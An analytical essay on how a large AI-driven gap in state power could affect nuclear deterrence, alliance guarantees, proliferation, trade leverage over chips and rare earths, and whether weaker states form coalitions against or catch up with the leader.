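Studies of nuclear crises leave out disputes in which one side gave in before a crisis began, and reanalyzing the same cases cannot fix this. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that having the larger arsenal is associated with winning a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but not when they are very different. A vastly inferior state will usually give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. Crises between very unequal states therefore involve weak states that have almost nothing to lose by refusing. For this reason, an extreme gap might produce few crises, most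 of them unusually dangerous.

Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that states usually know about each other's weapons before they enter a crisis. Those that still enter one tend to be well matched in strength and commitment, so the size of their arsenals doesn't predict who will win. Arsenals should matter more when a threat surprises its target, as the atomic bombs surprised Japan in 1945. A sudden AI breakthrough might have the same effect, because a state could enter a crisis it would have avoided if it had known what its opponent could do.

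### When states without nuclear weapons fight nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons have not always deterred much weaker opponents. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai in 1973, although it believed Israel had nuclear weapons. In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey examines why China, Egypt, Iraq and the Soviet Union chose to confront nuclear-armed opponents. He concludes that their governments took the nuclear threat seriously but thought they could keep their enemy from using the weapons.

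They did this mainly by limiting the war. Egypt, for example, aimed to retake a strip of land along the Suez Canal, which posed little danger to Israel's survival. States also sought support from powerful states, relied on the general horror of nuclear weapons, or kept chemical and biological weapons in reserve. Avey finds that militarily weak states are better placed to fight this way than strong ones, because a strong army might threaten the nuclear state's existence and so give it a reason to use the bomb.

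Ukraine later did something similar. In August 2024 its army invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. A lagging state might likewise fight a leading one without expecting a nuclear attack. But the leader might still defeat it with autonomous weapons, which do not arouse the same horror as nuclear ones. Avey's states survived because using the bomb would have harmed their enemies' own interests, but in an AI-driven war the leader would probably not need the bomb.

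### Would a patron still protect its allies?

About 30 states rely on extended deterrence, in which a patron promises to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb partly for that reason. In the earlier example, a state should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent to save an ally and up to 80 per cent to save itself. If the ally is worth 20 to an attacker whose *D* is also 100, the attacker will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, twice the patron's limit.

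Patrons try to narrow this gap by making it harder for themselves to stay out of a war. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea. These troops could not stop a full invasion alone, but an attack that killed thousands of them would put great pressure on an American president to respond.

If the patron were a lagging state, its nuclear weapons would still work, but the non-nuclear part of its promise to defend an ally would be much weaker. Suppose China led in AI and tried to seize islands from Japan. Today American ships and aircraft could join the fight, and the president would not have to consider nuclear weapons at first. If Chinese drones could quickly destroy those forces, the president would soon have to choose between nuclear escalation and giving up the islands, and most presidents would probably give them up. China might even disable American bases without killing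 many people, which would reduce the pressure to respond.

A patron that led in AI would find it easier to keep its promises to defend its allies. It could defeat most attackers without nuclear weapons, and missile defences would reduce the damage it risked. Perkovich suspects, based on Sechser and Fuhrmann's work, that nuclear superiority alone would not greatly improve the protection of American allies. An AI lead, however, would also improve conventional defence.

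A harder problem is that such a patron might no longer want allies. During the Cold War, the United States defended Western Europe partly to keep the region's factories out of Soviet hands. A state that could build whatever it needed at home would have less reason to take risks to defend Belgium or South Korea. It might still keep its promises because it valued its allies for other reasons or wanted to stop a rival from taking their land. But the allies would have little to bargain with, and the patron's protection would not cover threats from the patron itself.

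### Would more states build their own?

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

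Ukraine might not have been safe even if it had kept the warheads. It would first have had to gain control of them and find the money to maintain them, while Russia and the United States both pressed it to stop, and Russia might have attacked before it succeeded. The case is better evidence that a promise of restraint gives little protection if nobody will fight to enforce it. The Memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine.

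Several American allies have since become less willing to depend on promises:

- **Europe.** In March 2025 Donald Trump said he might not defend NATO members that spent too little on defence. The same week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate on extending French nuclear protection to other European countries, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should consider its nuclear options. In July, France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 Macron said France would build more warheads, having long had about 290.
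- **South Korea.** In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, 76 per cent of respondents wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung opposes this, but he has obtained Trump's approval for nuclear-powered submarines.
- **Japan.** In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government quickly repeated that it would not acquire them. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, though most of it is in Britain and France.

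These debates are mainly about Russia, China, North Korea and the reliability of the United States, and hardly about AI, but an AI gap would make the same worries worse. A French promise to defend Poland would also face de Gaulle's old objection, this time as a doubt that France would risk Paris to protect Poland.

A state that expected to fall far behind might see nuclear weapons as the only weapons that would not soon be obsolete. But a small arsenal might not survive an attack. If the leading state could destroy 95 per cent of warheads in a first strike and intercept 90 per cent of the rest, as in the earlier example, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation from a new nuclear state with 20 warheads. The remaining 10 per cent chance of losing a city might still deter a leading state that wanted only a mine or a port, but probably not one that feared for its own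 survival.

A new nuclear state would be in the most danger before it had any working weapons, because its enemies would have a reason to attack and it could not yet deter them with a nuclear threat. Iran was attacked at this stage in June 2025. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, got through this period partly because its artillery could hit Seoul. South Korea has no comparable way to threaten China, and it would first need to build plants to produce the material for a bomb.

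AI could make this period more dangerous by helping a leading state find signs of secret construction or unusual purchases in the data it collects. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection can prevent war if the state seeking weapons fears an attack more than being left defenceless. Friendly states can also press a state to give up its weapons programme. The United States pressed South Korea to abandon one in the 1970s and made Taiwan shut one down in 1988. A leading patron could now also threaten to cut off an ally's access to its AI systems.

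The states best able to build a bomb, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, already have American protection and would risk losing it if they tried. Poorer states outside any alliance need protection more, but few of them have the engineers or the nuclear material. For any state that decides to try, the safest time to start is before the leading AI state has pulled far ahead. States that expect an AI gap could therefore rush to build nuclear weapons years before anyone knows whether the gap will open.

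## Would trade and mutual dependence restrain the leading state?

Most states have no nuclear weapons, but many sell things a leading state would need, such as chips, minerals or food. A leading state that attacked its suppliers would hurt itself. The strength of this protection would depend on how much the leading state needed their goods and how quickly it could replace them.

### Does trade prevent war?

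Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce naturally leads to peace. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that trade and finance tied modern countries together so closely that even the winner of a war would lose by it.

In Fearon's bargaining model, lost trade is one of the costs of fighting. In the earlier example of an extreme gap, the strong side would accept no less than 0.93 of the stake. If war would also make it lose trade worth 0.30 of the stake, it would accept as little as 0.63. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note the objection that when one state is afraid to lose its trade, its enemy may be more willing to escalate. Trade could therefore make war either more or less likely overall.

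The evidence on whether economic ties prevent war is mixed. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar interests all went with fewer military disputes and wars. Only part of his explanation concerns trade. He also argued that rich countries have less to gain from seizing land, and that open financial markets let a government show it is serious by standing by a threat while investors flee. AI might strengthen the first effect but weaken the second, because a leading state that needed no foreign capital would risk little by frightening investors. Gartzke also claimed that these economic factors explain the peace among democracies, but Dafoe (2011) argued that this claim rested on statistical errors.

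The usual counterexample is the First World War. In 1913 Germany sold more to Britain than to any other country, and the two were at war a year later. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in a 2012 article that the crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had weaker economic ties to the other powers, and that the closely connected powers had settled several earlier crises peacefully. Their argument helps explain how the war started, but not why trade failed to stop it from spreading. Germany declared war on Russia even though it supplied nearly half of Russia's imports.

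### Fear of being cut off

Current trade may matter less than the trade a government expects in future. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) explains how the political scientist Dale Copeland used this idea to reconcile two opposing theories. Liberals say trade gives states more to lose from war, while realists say it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. Copeland argues that a state has a reason to keep the peace if it expects good trade to continue, but may fight before it becomes weaker if it expects its partners to cut it off.

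Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to a country and a war would be worth a total of 40. If the country expects ten more years of trade, peace is worth 100, so it should not fight. If it expects an embargo after one more year, peace is worth only 10, which is less than war, even though the country trades just as much today.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example of trade dependence leading to war. It bought most of its oil from the United States. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States cut off the oil, and Japan could either give up its expansion or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. It chose to seize them, and in December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep the fleet from interfering.

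Japan's economy was only 23 per cent as large as America's in 1940, and Copeland's theory does not fully explain why Japan still expected to do better by fighting. Monteiro and Debs suggest that Japan's weakness made peace unattractive. In their model, a powerful state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its control over trade. A weaker state therefore expects to keep only part of what it produces, roughly in proportion to its chance of winning a war. This expectation leads it to invest less.

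For example, suppose a country's output grows with the square root of its investment, and it would gain 100 a year, net of investment, if it kept all its output. If it expects to keep only 30 per cent, it will invest 9 per cent as much. The net gain, now shared between the two countries, falls to 51. If a war would cost the two of them together less than about 49 a year, there may be no peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting.

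In this model, war becomes more likely as the weaker state gets weaker, because it invests even less. It is hard to believe that a state with a 5 per cent chance of winning would be more willing to fight. The result depends on assuming that the winner can invest and produce freely in every later year, and that losses from war do not grow as the gap in power widens. Monteiro and Debs argue more persuasively that bodies such as the World Trade Organization reduce the danger by making a powerful state lose more if it singles out one country.

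A lagging state would probably not go to war just because the leader stopped buying its goods, since fighting would not bring the customers back. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan could hope to capture oilfields. The greater danger is that the leader withholds something a lagging state cannot do without and thinks it might be able to seize.

### Who needs whom more?

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how a large country could use trade to dominate a small one. His evidence included Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but this was only 1 or 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Germany could therefore threaten to stop trading, and Bulgaria had no comparable threat to make in return.

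Suppose a country that produces 1,000 a year and one that produces 20,000 exchange goods worth 100 a year. That trade equals 10 per cent of the smaller country's output and 0.5 per cent of the larger's. If the larger economy doubled every year, it would be about 23 times as large after four and a half years. If the trade and the smaller economy stayed the same size, the trade would then equal about 0.02 per cent of the larger country's output and still 10 per cent of the smaller's.

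These percentages can mislead, because the harm from losing a product may be much greater than its price. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Its sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, or a little over 0.1 per cent of American output, but without its machines the AI industry could not expand for long.

Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025) measures dependence between two countries by comparing how heavily each relies on imports from the other in each sector, with more weight on goods that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. By this measure, Taiwan has a lot of power over many countries because of its chips. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that China has an outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than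 the size of its economy would suggest.

Liu and Yang used data on 19 million events between 2001 and 2021, ranging from offers to talk to military threats. They found that when one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, diplomatic contacts and negotiations between the two countries increased by an average of 38 per cent the following year. The results do not show that the more powerful country got its way, because Liu and Yang cannot tell what would have happened without the negotiations.

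They also find that governments try to escape such dependence. When an election in one country worsened its relations with another, the second country bought less from the first. Hirschman came to think that he had made dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he pointed out that a small country will often work harder to escape than a large one will to keep it dependent, because the large country has many other concerns. AI could take away the small country's advantage, because a leading state could assign thousands of AI systems to watch every small country's attempts to find new suppliers and respond to each one.

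### Would a fully automated country still trade?

The theory of comparative advantage implies that trade and mutual dependence would probably restrain the leading state. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce.

Suppose an hour of robot labour in the leading state produces 100 solar panels or 50 sacks of coffee, while an hour of human labour in a lagging state produces one panel or two sacks. To grow a sack of coffee, the leading state gives up two panels and the lagging state gives up only half a panel. If they trade one panel for one sack, both gain.

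Suppose the lagging state has 1,000 hours of labour and trades 1,000 sacks of coffee for 1,000 panels. Making the panels itself would take all 1,000 hours, but growing the coffee takes 500, so trade saves it half its labour. The leader makes the panels in ten hours and would need 20 to grow the coffee, so it saves ten hours. If it has a million robot-hours available, that is 0.001 per cent of the total. The leader has a reason to trade, but it could stop at any time and lose very little.

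The gains from trade could also disappear. If robots improved much more at growing coffee than at making panels, the leader might do better to grow its own. Doubling their speed at both tasks wouldn't have this effect, because the leader would still give up two panels for each sack of coffee it grew. Shipping could cost more than the trade saved. And the theory assumes that labour stays in its own country, but the leader could send its robots to work on foreign farms.

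Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee foreign workers a decent income. In the example, the leader would never pay more than four panels for an hour of foreign labour, because it could grow two sacks itself in the time its robots took to make four panels. If panels became very cheap compared with food, a worker might not be able to live on four panels an hour.

Countries that sell minerals or have a lot of sunny land would be in a better position than those that sell labour, because robots can replace workers but not copper or land. But a buyer can often get the same mineral from another country, so suppliers have to act together to have much power. Arab oil producers did so in October 1973, when they stopped selling to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war. Oil prices roughly quadrupled. The United States kept supporting Israel but pushed it to withdraw from some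 of the territory it held, and the producers lifted the embargo after five months. High prices then encouraged drilling in Alaska and the North Sea.

### Watching and cutting off

The power to disrupt trade can come from controlling shared networks as well as from buying and selling. Banks, companies and internet users around the world rely on networks in which a few hubs handle much of the traffic. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by cutting others off (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as "a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system".

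The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, both to gather information and to isolate another country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

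A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman say the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that a whole country be removed from the internet. They disagree with scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to make countries vulnerable to each other and new hubs to appear over time. Both views may be right over different periods, because other countries can build a new hub given enough time.

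AI could make both methods more powerful, partly because it could read every message an agency intercepted. If other countries' hospitals, banks and ministries ran on AI systems in the leading state's data centres, the leading state's government could learn a great deal about those countries, and it could shut the systems off. A country that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would avoid both dangers, at least until it needed new chips.

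### Chips and rare earths

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones on machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML needs a light source that its American subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the Dutch government could not easily withhold the machines to put pressure on the United States.

The United States has used its place in this chain against China. Since 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC used American technology. Broader rules in October 2022 restricted sales of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. These controls are one reason American companies have much more computing power than Chinese ones.

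In 2025 China showed that it could retaliate. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and robots. In April, after Donald Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

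The United States then made concessions on chips. In April it had blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules. In July it said it would allow the sales again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to the deal on magnets. In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks China suspended these controls for a year, until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies, and cut some tariffs. China kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

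The United States has since relaxed its chip controls further. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A rule the following month allowed such sales case by case. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to China, and such lobbying is another way that trade can restrain a government. A leading state whose companies did not need foreign customers would face less of this pressure.

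The dispute shows that a country behind in AI can win concessions from the one ahead, but few other lagging states could do the same. China controlled nearly the whole supply of something the United States needed immediately, and its economy was large enough to survive American retaliation. Taiwan tried something similar on a small scale in September 2025, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

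### How long does a chokepoint last?

A supplier can hurt its customer only until the customer finds a substitute. If a country loses *h* for each month it goes without a product, has a stockpile that would last *S* months and needs *T* months to find a substitute, a cut-off would cost it about *h* × (*T* − *S*). The country should not concede more than that to avoid a cut-off. The supplier would also lose sales, and even a threat it never carries out encourages the customer to start on a substitute.

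Recent substitutes for chips and rare earths have taken years.

| What a country needed to replace | Progress towards a substitute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare earths, after China halted exports to Japan in 2010 | Japan cut China's share of its imports from almost 90 per cent to about 60 | More than 10 years |
| TSMC's chips, after Huawei lost access in 2020 | Huawei sold a phone in 2023 with a fairly advanced chip made in China | 3 years |
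| Advanced chips made in Taiwan | TSMC announced an Arizona factory in 2020, which began mass production in late 2024 | More than 4 years |
| Chinese magnets, after the 2025 controls | A large American factory, backed by the Pentagon, is due to open in 2028 | 3 years |
| ASML's EUV machines, blocked since 2019 | China had a prototype by 2025, according to Reuters, but it had not made working chips | Perhaps 10 years |

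Most of these substitutes are partial. Huawei's chip was several years behind TSMC's best, and TSMC still makes its newest chips in Taiwan first. Japan reduced its dependence partly by investing in an Australian mining company, but it still buys more rare earths from China than from anywhere else.

AI might shorten these times a lot for a leading state. Its AI systems could design new magnets or redesign machines to use other materials, and its robots could build the factories. If the United States could replace Chinese magnets in six months and kept a six-month stockpile, threatening to withhold them would give China no leverage. Some steps would still take time, such as digging a mine or testing a chip factory's thousands of processes. A lagging state could use AI for the same work, but it would probably take longer, so the leader would come to depend less on lagging states than they depend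 on it.

On the other hand, delays would set back a fast-growing leader more. If its economy would otherwise double every year, a cut-off that stopped all growth for six months would leave it about 29 per cent smaller than it would have been. A year's stoppage would leave it half the size, and a rival might catch up in the meantime. A country that supplied something essential to this growth would therefore have the most power over the leader while growth was fast and the leader had not yet found a substitute.

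The leading state's position would also depend on which country it was. If the United States led, it would still need Taiwanese factories, machines from the Dutch company ASML and Chinese minerals, but most companies in the chip industry are based in countries that rely on American protection and might be afraid to withhold anything. If China led, it would already have plenty of rare earths and would have had to find a way to make advanced chips without ASML's best machines. Foreign suppliers might then have very little to threaten it with.

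A supplier that expected to become replaceable would do best to bargain early. If it waited until the leader had built its own factories, it might still need the leader's chips but have nothing the leader wanted in return. In exchange for its goods, it would want something the leader could not easily take back, such as computers on the supplier's soil, rather than a promise of future trade. A second leading state willing to sell chips would give the supplier some protection, because neither leading state could then cut it off completely on its own.

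## Would weaker states combine against the leader or catch up with it?

A country that bargains alone with the leading state is easy to replace or punish. Lagging states might protect themselves better by acting together, or by copying or buying enough of the leader's technology to narrow the gap.

### Why a coalition might form

Balancing means arming or forming alliances to check a stronger state. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance because no higher authority protects them and each has to look after itself. A state far stronger than the rest might misuse its power one day, even if it behaves well now, so some of the others will arm or find allies in case it does. European states formed such coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz therefore thought that a world with only one superpower was the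 least durable kind. He also expected the superpower to weaken itself by taking on too much abroad.

After about a decade as the only superpower, the United States still faced no opposing coalition. Waltz answered that his theory could predict that a new balance would form, but not when. He thought that China, Japan, the European Union and eventually Russia might restore the balance. China's rise since then supports his view, although a prediction without a date is hard to prove wrong. Japan and most EU members, however, are still American allies.

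States that don't expect a dominant state to attack them may still build up their military strength to become more independent of it. The political scientist Christopher Layne calls this "leash-slipping." A lagging state that built its own AI to avoid relying on the leader's would be doing something similar.

### Why an extreme gap might prevent one

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so most would do better to side with it. Quarrels between other states would also be less dangerous, because everyone knew that whichever side the United States took would win. He thought the main threat was that the United States might lose interest in the rest of the world.

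Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that states have good reason to resist a country that is trying to become dominant. Once it has succeeded, each further increase in its power makes resistance more expensive and less likely to work, so there is less of it. If they are right, an extreme gap could be more stable than a moderate one, at least in the sense that nobody would try to overturn it.

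They describe several obstacles to a coalition. Every state would like the others to do the work, and members disagree about who should lead. Neighbours usually worry about each other more than about a superpower across an ocean, and a state that arms against the superpower may frighten its neighbours into siding with it. NATO overcame such problems in the Cold War partly because the United States led it and paid much of the cost, but the strongest state cannot lead a coalition against itself.

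Before 1800, too, states often failed to combine against a leader. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), which Brooks and Wohlforth draw on, covers eight international systems over 2,000 years and finds that this often happened because each state left balancing to the others. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last of them, had stood aside while the other five fell.

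Even successful coalitions can take a long time to win. European states needed seven coalitions and more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. A leading state whose economy doubled every year would be too far ahead for a coalition to match long before then. Lagging states would have to combine while the gap was still opening, when they would be least sure that they needed to.

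Scholars still disagree about how strong a rival must be before the leading state is no longer the only great power. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the United States is still the only superpower because it has by far the most military and economic resources. Joshua Shifrinson sets a lower standard in a Cato Institute essay. He points out that scholars count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union among the great powers of their day, although each was much weaker than the strongest state. By his standard, China's rise has already ended America's time as the only great power.

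China also shows that a follower can close much of a gap without a coalition. In 2006 its economy was a fifth the size of the American one at market exchange rates, according to Brooks and Wohlforth's figures. By 2025 it was more than 60 per cent as large, and it had grown largely by trading with the United States and its allies.

### How much could pooling achieve?

Suppose that one number measures each state's total economic and military strength, and that ten equal states face a leader. The table shows what happens if the ten pool everything they have, or if each contributes only half.

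| Leader's share of world capability | Share of each weaker state | Part of the gap that pooling closes | Full coalition, compared with the leader | Coalition at half effort, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | all of it | 2.3 times as strong | 1.2 times as strong |
| 60% | 4% | 64% | two thirds as strong | one third as strong |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5% | one nineteenth as strong | one thirty-eighth as strong |

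A coalition of everyone else can match the leader only if the leader has no more than half of world capability. If the members contribute half of what they have, that limit falls to a third.

Weaker states in a coalition against the leader are strongly tempted to contribute less. Suppose the coalition has ten members, and each unit a member spends gives the coalition protection worth three units, shared equally. The member gets back only 0.3 units for each unit it spends, so it does better to let the others contribute. Yet if all ten spent one unit, each would get back three.

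A coalition can help its members even if it would lose a war, because in Fearon's model a weaker side gets better terms if the stronger side would suffer heavy losses in defeating it. Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of how much fighting together would add to those losses. A leader with 60 per cent of world capability would lose about 2 per cent of its forces if it fought the ten states one at a time. If they fought as one army, the leader would still win, but it would lose about 25 per cent. If the coalition fought at half effort, the leader would lose only about 6 per cent, so free-riding would remove most of the benefit of fighting together. Against a leader with 95 per cent of world capability, even a full coalition would destroy only about 0.1 per cent of its forces.

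Weaker states' willingness to join a coalition against the leader can matter more than their combined strength. In 2006 the United States had 27.5 per cent of world output and 46 per cent of world military spending, so the other states together could have outspent it. But among the seven major powers in Brooks and Wohlforth's table, the United States accounted for 66 per cent of military spending, four of its allies for another 24 per cent, and China and Russia for the remaining 10 per cent.

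Weaker states have more influence when two leaders are closely matched. If each leader had 45 per cent of world capability and all other states together had 10, those states could give either leader a majority by joining it. That influence would disappear if one leader pulled more than ten points ahead of the other.

### Wars with states that refuse to submit

Even if nobody could balance against the leader, it might still fight many wars. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agrees with Wohlforth that a world with one superpower has no wars between great powers. But during the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other for help. When there is only one superpower, the small states it threatens have no such protector. Most will give in, but for some, giving in is worse than resisting.

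Monteiro expects these wars even if the superpower only wants to keep things as they are. A small state unsure of the superpower's intentions may build up its weapons, or test what the superpower will tolerate by making a small change, such as seizing some territory. The superpower may then attack to stop it. If the superpower withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight each other.

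His figures support the first part of this argument.

| Period | Great powers | Share of their years spent at war | New wars per great power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Up to eight at a time | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1946–89 | United States and Soviet Union | 16% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2011 | United States | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row covers 22 years, and the United States was at war in 13 of them, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro considers the period too short to test his theory.

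The comparison with the Cold War also exaggerates the change, because the second row averages two superpowers and the United States did nearly all the fighting it records. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, so it was at war in about 13 of those 44 years, or 30 per cent. The share of years it spent at war therefore roughly doubled after the Cold War rather than nearly quadrupling. Eleven of its 13 years at war since the Cold War also came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which might have led to a long war in any international system. This record supports the modest claim that a dominant state can fight repeatedly without another great power stopping it. It covers only one country and four wars, which is too little evidence to show that having one superpower makes war more common.

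Monteiro limits his theory to superpowers that cannot control every other state's foreign policy, so it might not apply to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. In his terms, even North Korea is a major power, because its nuclear weapons can deter the United States. If a leading state could disarm such countries, more states would lack protection, but fewer could hope to resist. Wars against defiant states might therefore be most common when the gap in power is large enough to leave weak states without a protector but too small to make defiance hopeless.

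### Copying, stealing and buying

Some military innovations spread within a few years, while others stay with a handful of countries for generations. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz attributes this mainly to how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet only a few navies have run large carriers well, because the ships are very expensive and crews need years of practice. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. New groups adopted it quickly, while established ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. The pioneer tends to keep its lead longest when an innovation is expensive and requires a lot of reorganisation.

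AI is hard to place in this scheme because models are cheap to download but very expensive to train at the frontier. Reorganising an army around autonomous weapons may be hard for everyone, and hardest for an army whose careers and budgets are built around tanks and pilots. This could help a lagging state under pressure to change. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, little more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

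A lagging state may not need the best AI to defend itself. Weisiger expects many of the military benefits of fast machine decisions to arrive well before AGI. He also thinks that well-supplied defences using advanced AI would become even harder to attack. Both effects would help a state that is a generation behind in software but has plenty of weapons, though they would help it much less if it ran out of drones in the first week.

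Espionage can sharply reduce the time a follower needs to catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave the Soviet Union details of its design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A thief could take an AI model much more easily than a bomb, because the model is a file. Information about the machines that run it is also valuable. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China.

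But stealing a model lets a follower catch up only briefly. If the leader is improving its AI quickly, the follower must keep stealing to keep up. It also needs enough chips to run the stolen model. Otherwise, a leader with the same model and far more computing power will still outpace it.

Weaker states can use open-weight models without the risks of theft, but only if developers are willing to publish them. Some developers currently have a reason to publish because American and Chinese companies are competing, and free models win users and influence. A single leading state with no serious rival would have less to gain from publication. Its government might also forbid it for fear of misuse, leaving everyone else with only the models they had already downloaded.

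Buying chips also requires a willing seller. In November 2025 the United States allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Such sales improve the buyer's position relative to other lagging states, but the seller can choose how much to sell and keep its own lead.

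All these methods take time, and a leader that sees another state catching up may consider attacking first.

### Cheap means of mass harm

A lagging state that could not match the leader's forces might look for a cheap way to kill very large numbers of the leader's people. Biological weapons are the usual example, and AI might make them easier to develop. A state with such a weapon could deter an invader it could not defeat by convincing it that victory might be followed by a catastrophe at home.

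A weaker state would find it hard to deter the leader with a biological weapon. The disease could spread back to the state that released it, so the threat is difficult to believe unless that state is about to be destroyed. Demonstrating the weapon would be an atrocity, and describing it would help the leader prepare a defence. A rich state with advanced AI might also develop vaccines and detectors much faster than a poor one.

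A weapon that would deter a state from invading for territory can also lead it to invade because it fears the weapon itself. Suppose an invasion would carry a 10 per cent chance of an attack that did 100 units of damage to the leading state. The expected damage is 10, so the leader should not invade to seize a mine worth 5. Now suppose the leader also believes there is a 1 per cent chance each year that terrorists will steal the weapon or that it will escape by accident, and that either would do the same damage. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18 per cent. If an invasion would remove that danger and do the leader no other harm, the leader should invade, because an expected loss of 10 is better than one of 18.

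Syria's chemical weapons served as a deterrent but later drew a threat of attack. The government built them largely to deter Israel, which had stronger conventional forces and, Syria believed, nuclear weapons. In August 2013, after a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its arsenal. The United States was responding to the weapons' use, mostly against Syrians, as well as their existence. A leading state worried about pandemics might act before any attack, demanding to inspect every laboratory in the world and treating a refusal as evidence of guilt.

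### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries such as Canada, Japan and France are often called middle powers because they have considerable influence but could not compete alone with the United States or China. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Davos that such countries had to act together or stronger ones would decide their future. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between superpowers and giant technology companies.

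Researchers have proposed coalitions with different aims. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends that middle powers pool their money, talent and computing power to build advanced AI together. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement among middle powers to stop anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. Its members would use trade restrictions to pressure other countries.

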